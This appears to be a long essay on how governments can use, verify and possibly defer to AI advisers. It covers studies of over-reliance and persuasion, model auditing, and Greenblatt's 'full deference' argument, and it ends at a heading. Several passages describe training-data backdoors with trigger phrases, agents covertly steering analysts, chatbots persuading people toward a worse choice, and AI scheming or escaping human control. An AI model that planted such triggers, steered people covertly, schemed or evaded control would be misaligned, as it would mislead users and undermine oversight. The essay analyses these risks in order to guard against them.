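In a 2025 study, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who didn't use them. Some users left out important symptoms, and some ignored correct suggestions.

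Other recent results are more encouraging. Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians and an AI assess cases separately, then had the AI write a comparison of the two assessments. The clinicians scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the AI went first, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, so it helped the clinicians, but they did not measurably improve on its accuracy.

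*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied American investors whose wealth-management platform introduced a chatbot. Those who adopted it shifted 7.6 percentage points more of their investment from individual stocks to index funds. This reduced the expected annual return they lost to poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points, and the least diversified investors gained most. Investors chose whether to use the chatbot, so the study is weaker evidence that the chatbot caused these changes than a randomised trial would be. But they were investing their own money, and the standard advice to diversify is good.

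### Giving up "I don't know"

People can protect themselves from bad decisions by admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI weakens this protection. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The experiments used questions that the AI model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice couldn't count as sensible delegation.

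In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The second found an even larger drop, from 44% to 3%. The third, with 812 people, also measured confidence, and some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence (0–100) |
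|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, unpaid | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, unpaid | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, paid | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, paid | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Under these rules, answering pays only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. People with AI were far more confident than that, so they kept answering. Based on the figures in the table, they lost about 6.4 cents per question, compared with 1.3 cents for people without AI.

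Payment helped a little. People consulted the AI less often and gave more correct answers when money was at stake. In the next experiment, where participants were reminded of the payment before every question, payment raised the share of questions that AI users declined to answer from 2% to 8%. Paid participants without AI declined 41%. The effect was much the same in the final experiment, which displayed the advice automatically.

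These experiments suggest that an official with no view on a question may treat a fluent answer as knowledge. They don't show how often an AI that is usually right would mislead people, because the advice was almost always wrong. Work by Shaw and Nave, which Marcoccia and colleagues summarise, also found that people who consulted an AI that was wrong became less accurate and more confident.

People who already have an answer behave differently. Researchers often measure how far they move:

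weight given to advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official gives a ceasefire a 20% chance of holding, sees an AI estimate of 90%, and settles on 43%. The official gave the advice about a third of the weight, which Marcoccia and colleagues cite as typical in earlier research on advice. Bokros's formula implies that an official who was 95% confident that the AI was better placed to judge should have settled on 86.5%. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) also reports research in which people underused good advice. So the same ministry may rely too much on AI for unfamiliar questions and too little for questions its officials know well.

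Disagreement with AI advice can also leave people less sure of themselves. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people predicted how much money another player had given them, then saw a conflicting estimate that the researchers had labelled as coming from an AI. Their confidence fell, especially among those who rejected the estimate. The experiment had no group without advice, so something else may have caused some of the drop.

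### Preferring people but following machines

What people say about AI advice is a poor guide to how much it influences them. Even their stated preferences vary. MIT Sloan (2025) describes a review that found people often prefer human decisions even when AI performs better, but readily turn to AI to forecast stock trends. But in a study of 3,600 Americans reported in University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), people preferred human expertise for stock market predictions.

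*Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"; Antipov, 2026) describes three experiments in which the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes compared the preferences of more than 1,250 people with their behaviour. At the start, most participants said they would rather have financial advice from a person than from an AI. They then made an investment with real money at stake, received advice from a randomly assigned adviser, and could change the amount. The AI's advice changed their investments about as much as the human's did. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them just as much.

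The researchers didn't test whether the advice was good, so the participants may have been right to follow it. In three other paid experiments with 1,176 people, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found that participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's, but most picked the professional when they could choose an adviser.

Attitudes to AI may still matter in some tasks. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports that people who felt more positive about AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones when an AI guided them, but not when a person did.

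Experts follow AI advice too. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate a programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They faced five decisions, each with two reasonable options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. The researchers had randomly chosen which option the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. The analysts chose that option almost every time, and about half of those surveyed later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's.

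These analysts didn't necessarily make a mistake, since both options were defensible. But if every department uses the same agent, its preferences could settle hundreds of such choices across a government, and the officials might sincerely report that they had decided for themselves. A ministry therefore can't rely on its staff's scepticism to prevent this. But it can have some staff record their choices before they see the advice, and compare those with the choices other staff make after seeing it.

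### Persuasion

An AI that persuades people can do them good. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A British experiment, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), found that people learned as much from researching political topics with a chatbot as from searching the internet.

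AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), the experiment had 3,700 participants, and the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34% when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. When it promoted the better fund, the share rose by over 20 points.

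The chatbot corrected more than half of the 36% of people who would otherwise have chosen wrongly, and misled a little under half of the 64% who would have chosen rightly. It can seem better at misleading people than at helping them because fewer people had room to improve. In Davidson's terms, its persuasion was roughly symmetric, so its success in convincing someone was very weak evidence that it was right.

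Human advisers whom the researchers paid to persuade also swayed people, but significantly less than the chatbot did. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice made no difference. Requiring AI advisers to disclose their makers' interests may therefore do little for users, although it would help outside testers know what to look for.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Special training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and different instructions by up to 27%, largely by getting the models to pack more information into each conversation. The study doesn't show that every convincing AI is inaccurate, but it gives governments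 a reason to avoid advisers whose developers have trained them to win people over.

Convincing advice also doesn't always change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports an experiment in which people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. People may be surer of their own views about giving to charity than about index funds.

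### The arithmetic of overruling

Suppose an AI answers 90% of a ministry's yes-or-no questions correctly, an official answers 75% correctly, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 questions, they would get these results:

| | Official right | Official wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 675 | 225 |
| AI wrong | 75 | 25 |

The official and the AI disagree on 300 questions, and the AI is right on 225 of them, or 75%. An official who always follows the AI gets 900 answers right, while one who overrules it in a random half of their disagreements gets 825. An official who knew exactly when to overrule it would get 975, so human judgement could still add a lot, but only if more than half of the decisions to overrule are correct.

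Odds make the calculation quicker. The AI is right nine times for each time it is wrong, and the official is right three times for each mistake. Dividing nine by three gives odds of three to one that the AI is right when they disagree.

If the AI and the official tend to make the same mistakes, the official has less reason to overrule the AI. Suppose both are wrong on 70 questions instead of 25. The official alone is right on 30 questions and the AI alone is right on 180, so the AI is right in 86% of their disagreements.

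#### Good reasons to overrule

The official may have specific evidence that the AI lacked. This justifies overruling the AI only if it favours the official's answer by more than three to one, not counting what the official usually knows. For example, a secret report might be of a kind that turns up four times as often when the official's answer is right as when it is wrong. Such a report would raise the chance that the official is right from 25% to about 57%. Where secrecy rules allow, it is better to show the AI the report and ask again, as with Lange's fourth condition.

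The question may also be of a type that the AI is known to answer badly. If the AI is right only half the time about a region that its training data barely cover, and the official is still right 75% of the time there, the official is right in 75% of their disagreements.

An official's confidence on a particular question can also count, if the official has usually been right when confident. Suppose an official is right 95% of the time when certain, and the AI's accuracy on those questions is still 90%. The odds of being right are then 19 to one for the official and nine to one for the AI, so the official is right in 68% of disagreements. But many people don't know when to be certain. In the experiment that Salvador describes, people whose confidence matched their accuracy used it sensibly, with 48% moving towards the advice when they had low confidence and 14% when they had high confidence.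 The difference was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

#### A bad reason to overrule

Surprise alone isn't enough reason to overrule an AI. Officials should consult a better-informed adviser because it will sometimes reach conclusions they wouldn't. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes a study in which people rated counterintuitive health advice as less credible than intuitive advice, whoever gave it. The gap was wider when the medical risk was high. If officials behave similarly, they will most want to overrule an AI when its advice is unexpected and the decision is serious.

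#### When one mistake costs more

The official sometimes has options besides obeying the AI or ignoring it. Suppose an engineer thinks a dam is unsafe and the AI disagrees, with the same accuracies as before. If the dam seemed equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, there is still a 25% chance that the engineer is right. That is enough to justify an inspection, because a burst dam would be far worse than an unnecessary inspection. If the AI raises the alarm and the engineer disagrees, the case for inspecting is even stronger.

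### Ways to use advice better

People are often advised to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think for themselves, in this and other ways, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But in a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. In Everett's trial, the order made no significant difference. Judging first seems to make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. A ministry should still have officials answer some questions first, because without a record of their unaided answers nobody can calculate when to overrule the AI.

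Explanations can make over-reliance worse. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation when it came with an explanation, even if the recommendation was wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing an AI's reasoning steps encourages people to credit it with understanding and defer to it for the wrong reasons. The paper advises against asking models to give users reasons at all. But officials would then lose the calculations and quotations they can check, so it seems better to ask for both the reasons and the opposing case. The debate experiments described earlier support this, since people's answers improved after a debate but not after hearing a single adviser. However, those experiments used two AI debaters, and a single AI might argue only weakly against its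 own recommendation.

To decide when to overrule an AI, people need to know how confident it is in its answer. If an AI that is right 90% of the time is only 60% sure of an answer, and its confidence is well calibrated, an official who is right 75% of the time should be right in two-thirds of their disagreements. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers without making them more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But an earlier study by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores changed how much people trusted an AI without improving their joint decisions, partly because the people had too little knowledge that the AI lacked.

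The most direct approach is to train people on an AI's known errors. Ángel Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave some participants short descriptions of where an AI tended to fail in tasks such as spotting fake reviews. The descriptions helped them reject its mistakes and rely on it more where it was accurate. General lessons about AI may not be enough. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training still scored about 14 points lower when the researchers planted errors in half of the AI's recommendations.

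Knowing about an error sometimes lets people correct advice instead of rejecting it. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the language models tested recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did, with little reduction in long-term volatility. An investor who knows this can keep the recommended spread of investments but hold more shares. Testers have to renew their descriptions of a model's errors after each update to the model.

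A ministry with limited time should first tell its officials where the AI fails and how sure it is of each answer, since both can help them separate good advice from bad. It should ask for the opposing case only on large decisions, where the extra reading is worth it.

### Losing the skill to disagree

This assumes that officials keep the skills they had before AI arrived. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors weren't randomly assigned, and changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

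Randomised experiments show that AI can also prevent people from gaining skills. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish school students maths practice with or without GPT-4. Compared with students who practised without it, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In early 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a similar result for software developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, while those who didn't scored 67%.

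Few people mind that calculators have weakened their long division, but ministries need skilled officials to notice new kinds of AI error, check the AI's past answers, and take over if it fails. If an official's accuracy drops from 75% to 60%, the AI will be right in 86% of their disagreements instead of 75%. The official then has good reason to defer more often, but deferring gives them less practice, which may lower their accuracy further.

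Officials could keep in practice by judging old cases with known outcomes without AI, since their mistakes would harm nobody. The results would also show whether their accuracy is still 75%. Handling live cases without AI would keep them in practice too, but at the accuracies used earlier, it would produce about 15 extra mistakes per 100 cases.

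## What outsiders need to verify before relying on an AI

Suppose a ministry has tested its AI adviser thoroughly, and its officials know when to overrule it. The adviser estimates a 1% risk that a proposed new model will escape human control, and the government allows the model to be trained. The opposition suspects that the adviser's developer shaped the estimate, and a neighbouring country suspects that the government did. Both may be wrong, but neither has seen the ministry's tests. To settle such disputes, people who distrust an AI's makers need a way to find out whether the AI is trustworthy.

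What outsiders can find out depends on their skills, time and access. Finnveden notes that people who lack the technical basics or the time have to rely on an AI's track record or on endorsements from people they trust. A state with its own AI industry can repeat a developer's main experiments, or even a whole training run. Auditors have the skills but need the developer to give them access.

| What the developer discloses | What a citizen can do | What an auditor can do | What a rival state can do | Trade secrets at stake |
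|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for the model's conduct | Read them and try a few questions | Test each rule thousands of times | Test each rule, if it can get access to the model | Hidden instructions |
| Training method and data | Read a description | Inspect samples and question staff | Repeat key experiments | The data and the recipe |
| Test results | Read a summary | Rerun the tests | Rerun the public tests | Unreleased abilities |
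| Proof that the model in use is the tested one | Compare published codes | Check the developer's servers | Check chips, if inspectors may visit | The model itself |
| Record of changes | See when the model changed | Compare stored versions | Repeat old questions and look for differences | Recent fixes and methods |

### Rules and training data

Rules are the easiest thing to disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents on how their models should behave, but outsiders still have to test whether the models follow them.

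Finnveden points out that if training simply teaches a model to imitate its data, outsiders mainly need to see the data. But the data is valuable, and there is far too much of it to read. One partial solution is constitutional AI, in which a model helps generate its own training data by following a short list of written principles. The developer can publish the principles and keep the data secret, although outsiders then have to trust that the developer used those principles and no others.

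Inspecting a sample of the training data may not help much. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. Suppose a developer's data contain a billion documents, and an auditor reads a random million. The sample has about a 22% chance of including at least one of the 250, and the auditor would still have to recognise it. An employee who knows about the planted documents could greatly shorten the search by reporting them, which is one reason Finnveden recommends good whistleblower policies.

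A rival state may distrust the employees and the auditors too. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check large training runs that relies less on anyone's word:

1. The chips occasionally save a short code that identifies the model at that moment.
2. The developer keeps a record of the data, the program and the intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and check that the codes match the record.
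4. They rerun short stretches of the training, on computers that both sides trust, to confirm that the recorded data really produce the recorded versions.

This requires inspectors to know where the chips are, so a state could cheat by hiding some. It also works best for rules a program can check, such as a limit on the amount of computing. A rule like "don't bias the model" is much harder to check this way.

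### Is this the model that the auditors tested?

The identifying code in Shavit's scheme is called a hash. A program calculates it from the model's files, and changing a single number in those files gives a completely different hash. A developer can safely publish the hash because nobody can reconstruct the model from it. Auditors can record the hash of the model they tested and later check that the model running on the developer's servers has the same hash.

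A hash covers only the files that went into it, but a chatbot's answers also depend on its instructions and on the documents it can search. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and started publishing the instructions. A hash of the model alone wouldn't have revealed the change.

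Outsiders who can't inspect the servers can compare a model's answers with those of a reference copy. In 2024, Irena Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those of the versions Meta had released. This was possible because anyone can download Llama. For a secret model, an auditor would have to keep a reference copy. The method would also miss rare changes. If a change affects one question in a million, someone who asks 10,000 random questions has about a 1% chance of finding it.

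A public log could list the date, hash and reason for every change to the model or its instructions. People relying on last year's audit could then see how much had changed since. If the reason for a change would expose a security flaw, the developer could publish the hash immediately and the reason later.

### Checking the answer instead of the maker

Outsiders would need to verify much less about an AI if they could check its advice directly. Finnveden suggests that an AI could attach a long justification to each answer, ideally one whose every step people can check separately, as in a proof. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) similarly includes falsifiability among three properties that should support trust in an AI, along with competence and good intellectual conduct.

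This works for a calculation, and it protects trade secrets completely. But a strategy is much harder to check, so people relying on one still need to know about the AI and whoever controls it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has treated a developer's control over its own model as a security risk. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

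According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The court found the Pentagon had sufficient grounds for its concern, which doesn't mean that Anthropic had tampered with Claude. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

A developer that can update a model can change its advice, which could concern any government that buys that advice. The government could run a fixed copy on its own computers and check the copy's hash to confirm that it hasn't been altered. This would prevent the developer from changing the copy later, but it wouldn't remove anything built in during training, and the copy would miss later improvements.

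Citizens also have to worry about government influence over AI. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A government that can punish a developer may be able to influence its models. Before relying on a government's AI adviser, the public needs evidence that neither the developer nor the government has slanted it.

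### Who tests the models now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers but doesn't require outside audits. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws for three years.

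The US government tests models through a Commerce Department centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST, the federal standards agency, says the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards. So developers will share sensitive models with testers they trust to keep secrets.

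But the public learns little from government vetting. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House has no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders won't know the criteria or which companies are covered, and will have to take the word of the White House and the companies. Secret testing protects trade secrets, but people who distrusted the company now have to trust the government as well.

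In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that calls for an independent external auditor at each company that trains or deploys frontier models. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). President Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

Who chooses the auditor also matters. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they select, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports this idea. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned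 auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. It is harder to spot-check an AI's honesty than a factory's smoke, but a central fund and random assignment would work just as well for AI.

### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation based on five principles:

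- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in AI companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people
- pacing the most advanced AI development

The plan would let the government block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, which would give testers time to work.

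Embedding evaluators inside AI companies would add the most to what outsiders can learn now. With access like an employee's, these evaluators could watch the training, read unpublished test results and see whether the company had changed the model after an audit. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

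*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules in its own favour. Amodei has a conflict of interest, since large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. That is a good reason for someone else to write the details, but it doesn't justify letting companies keep testing themselves.

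Passing a law may also be easier than finding qualified testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that most of what an earlier OpenAI proposal depended on, including measurement methods and institutions to assess models, didn't exist yet.

These laws would also leave out some tests that people relying on AI advice need. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei had earlier called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A model could pass the tests in all four areas and still tell ministers what they want to hear, so auditors of an AI adviser would need to test for honesty and political slant as well.

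### A budget office for AI

Finnveden proposes a non-partisan government agency that would use the best AI to advise on policy. It would be modeled on the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress set up in the 1970s to rely less on the president's budget figures. The agency would make the government less dependent on AI companies and on partisan AI advisers developed by the executive branch. Alternatively, the government could require all the AI it uses to be neutral and honest, and set up a non-partisan body to check this.

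The CBO has a good reputation among economists. Finnveden cites a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed, and none disagreed, that it had issued credible forecasts about both parties' proposals, given the legal limits on what it may assume. But an AI agency would lack some of the advantages that helped the CBO earn that reputation.

People can eventually check many of the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) forecasts. In 2010, the CBO predicted that about 21 million people would get health insurance through new online exchanges in 2016, and only about half as many did. Critics have used this error against the CBO ever since, which they could do only because the forecast was public and specific. If an AI agency advised on whether deterrence would hold for twenty years, its critics and defenders would not have such a record.

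The CBO's economists also build their own models and can explain them. An AI agency would probably have to use a company's model, so it would need a legal right to the access that auditors need. Without it, the agency might only be passing on the company's advice under its own, more respected name.

The CBO doesn't make policy recommendations either. An AI agency could likewise estimate the risk of the new model and leave ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable. It would avoid many of the disputes about values that could make one party stop trusting it.

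Finally, the leaders of the two chambers of Congress, not the president, appoint the CBO's director. CAISSI has no such protection. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. An agency like this may do excellent technical work, but the opposition has little reason to believe its conclusions. A country that wants an AI counterpart to the CBO should have its legislature appoint the director and require the agency to publish its methods.

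Finnveden also argues for starting early, because a reputation takes years to build. An agency founded during a crisis would have no track record when people most needed its advice.

### Evaluators who want opposite results

One agency may never satisfy everyone. Forethought wants as many people as possible to have some technically skilled institution they trust to check AI, for example by having evaluators with different politics examine the same system.

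An evaluator's approval means more if it would have preferred to find a fault. Suppose a friendly evaluator approves 95% of sound AI advisers and 60% of unsound ones, while a hostile evaluator approves 70% of sound ones and 10% of unsound ones. For an adviser that seemed equally likely to be sound or unsound, these would be the chances that it is sound after each result:

| Evaluator | After approval | After rejection |
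|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 61% | 11% |
| Hostile | 88% | 25% |

The government should publicise approval from its opponents' evaluator, and worry most if its own evaluator rejects the AI adviser. Both evaluators need equal access to the model. If only the government's allies can examine it, the public will only see approval from the government's own side, which is weaker evidence than approval from its opponents.

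Groups that distrust each other could also train their own AI systems and compare the answers. Most political parties can't afford to train a leading model. They could adapt one that is free to download, but their versions would share its flaws. Rival states with their own AI industries can train their own models. If both states' AI advisers put the risk of the new model at 10%, neither government has to trust the other's system. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence if one country had trained its model on the other's answers.

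Forethought adds that companies, governments and opposition parties may need access to powerful AI advisers at about the same time. If an opposition party gets its adviser a year after the government does, it can't check the decisions the government makes in that year.

### Agreeing on the method first

Opponents may find it easier to agree on a method while neither knows which side it will favour. Before anyone asks whether to allow the new model, the government and the opposition could agree in writing on which AI systems to consult, how to word the question and which tests each system must pass. They could also agree to delay training if the average risk estimate is above 5%.

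This works only if the answer is hard to guess. Anybody can ask today's models about gun control or immigration, so the parties already have a good idea of what the answers would be. It should work better for questions that depend on evidence nobody has yet, such as how a future model will behave in its tests.

Politicians can also abandon a method once they see its results. By the CBO's usual method, the tax and spending law that Congress passed in 2025 would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Republican senators instead used a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue anyway, which removed most of the cost from the estimate. They were free to switch, but the switch was obvious because the CBO had a usual method. With a written agreement about AI advice, a government would likewise have to act publicly if it dropped its chosen adviser after an unwelcome answer.

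### Whom the public trusts

Surveys suggest people want outsiders to check AI. In a 2025 survey of Americans by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 72% said independent experts should run safety tests, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for AI companies (respondents could choose more than one). Only 2% fully trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, and 29% trusted it somewhat.

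A budget office for AI would start at a disadvantage because it would be part of the government. In a Pew Research Center report from the same year, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

Approval from one country may not persuade people in another. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. An American certificate for an American model would therefore leave many foreigners unconvinced, even if the testing was excellent.

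These surveys show whom people say they trust, but not what evidence would change their minds. Finnveden suggests describing possible safeguards and test results to groups such as officials, AI researchers and supporters of each party, and asking what would convince them. The answers would need careful interpretation, because people find it hard to predict their reactions to situations they have never faced.

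In a more realistic test, researchers would secretly train one of two AI advisers to favour its developer. They would then give people from each party the same kinds of audit reports, hashes and change records for both advisers, and ask them which one they would rely on. If people trusted both equally, the disclosures would be useless to them, however much information they contained.

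## Whether and when to hand decisions over to AI

So far, officials have been free to ignore the AI's advice. But if an AI judges better than they do, and outsiders can verify this, a government might ask why officials should have the last word. Some writers think it would be safer, under the right conditions, to let AI systems make the most important decisions themselves.

### Losing control and giving up decisions

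A government can hand decisions over to an AI without giving up control of it, and vice versa. It has handed over decisions if the AI makes them in practice, even if a minister still signs the papers. It has given up control if it could no longer stop the AI from doing serious harm.

| | People can still stop the AI | People can no longer stop the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People decide | A minister asks an AI for a forecast | An AI runs the security of every government computer, but ministers make all the policy |
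| The AI decides | An AI assigns hospital beds, and managers can switch it off | An AI runs the economy and the army |

In the top right case, ministers could truthfully say that humans make all the decisions, but they would still rely completely on the AI not to turn against them.

Conversely, an AI that never lies and always obeys may still be a bad policymaker. It might be more willing than the public to borrow money or risk a war. Evidence that an AI is honest and obedient is therefore a better reason to give it access to sensitive systems than to let it choose the government's aims.

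People may hand decisions over to AI without noticing. Suppose AI agents in a laboratory complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. A supervisor who spent one minute on each would need about 167 hours to check one day's work. The supervisor may still press "approve", but this no longer protects anyone. A minister who gets every briefing from the same AI is in a similar position, even if nobody has formally given the AI any power.

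It can also be unclear whether people have lost control. A company's employees could ruin it if they all acted together, but we wouldn't normally say that its owners had lost control, because the employees would struggle to coordinate and have little reason to try. Copies of one AI model would probably coordinate much more easily than employees, so a government that depends on several different AI systems, each checking the others, is safer than one that depends on a single system.

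### Greenblatt's strategy

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks people will find it increasingly hard to avoid handing decisions over to AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how companies that would prefer to keep their human staff may have to replace them with AI to compete with automated rivals, and how armies may face the same choice.

Greenblatt uses "full deference" to mean that AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and choosing a strategy. People would still decide long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth. The AIs would obey a particular group of people or a human institution, tell it the truth and let it change their instructions.

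The argument has four steps:

1. As AI becomes more capable, refusing to defer becomes uncompetitive, and people eventually lose the ability to control the systems anyway.
2. If people have to defer, it is safest to do so to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed for the work.
3. These systems don't have to be perfect if they reliably make their successors better aligned and wiser.
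4. Deferring in a hurry would still be extremely dangerous, so more time for safety work would be much better.

The second step rests partly on the earlier claim that weaker systems are less likely to scheme. They are also easier to supervise and less dangerous if someone steals them. They would be slower, but Greenblatt doesn't think this matters much. Suppose people need three months to prepare a safe handover. After that, an AI that works 20 times as fast as a person would do a year's work in 18 days, and one that works 500 times as fast would do it in 18 hours. The faster AI saves less than three weeks, so it would save no time overall if preparing to trust it took a month longer.

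Greenblatt worries that companies will do the opposite, because handing decisions to an existing model sounds more frightening than training a stronger one. They may therefore put off preparing for a handover while they build systems that are harder to trust.

### The basin of good deference

Greenblatt hopes that AI systems could be stable in the way that a ball near the bottom of a bowl is, rolling back when nudged. He says they are in the "basin of good deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, without causing a catastrophe or letting one happen along the way.

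The flaws in the first generation of AI matter less than its ability and willingness to find and repair them. Suppose it has 10 serious flaws, and each generation repairs half the flaws it inherits and introduces 2 new ones. The number falls to 7, then 5.5, and eventually settles at about 4. If each generation repairs only a tenth, the number rises to 11, then 11.9, and heads towards 20. A scheming AI would not repair any flaw that served its plans.

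Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to enter. Keeping AI in the basin also takes work. If developers put 100 units of effort into making AI more capable and 30 into keeping it there, Greenblatt would call this a "deference-goodness tax" of 30%. The tax could be negligible, or it could be 1,000%. If it is high, the AIs need a longer lead over less careful rivals, although they might gain time by negotiating with those rivals or persuading governments to slow everyone down.

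Greenblatt tentatively estimates that AIs given a good start would have an over 90% chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about a month. But this estimate applies only if people have already dealt with scheming, which Greenblatt thinks is probably most of the remaining risk for a careful developer. If there were a 30% chance that the AIs were scheming, and scheming always led to disaster, a 90% chance of success otherwise would mean only a 63% chance overall.

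### Passing the work on in small steps

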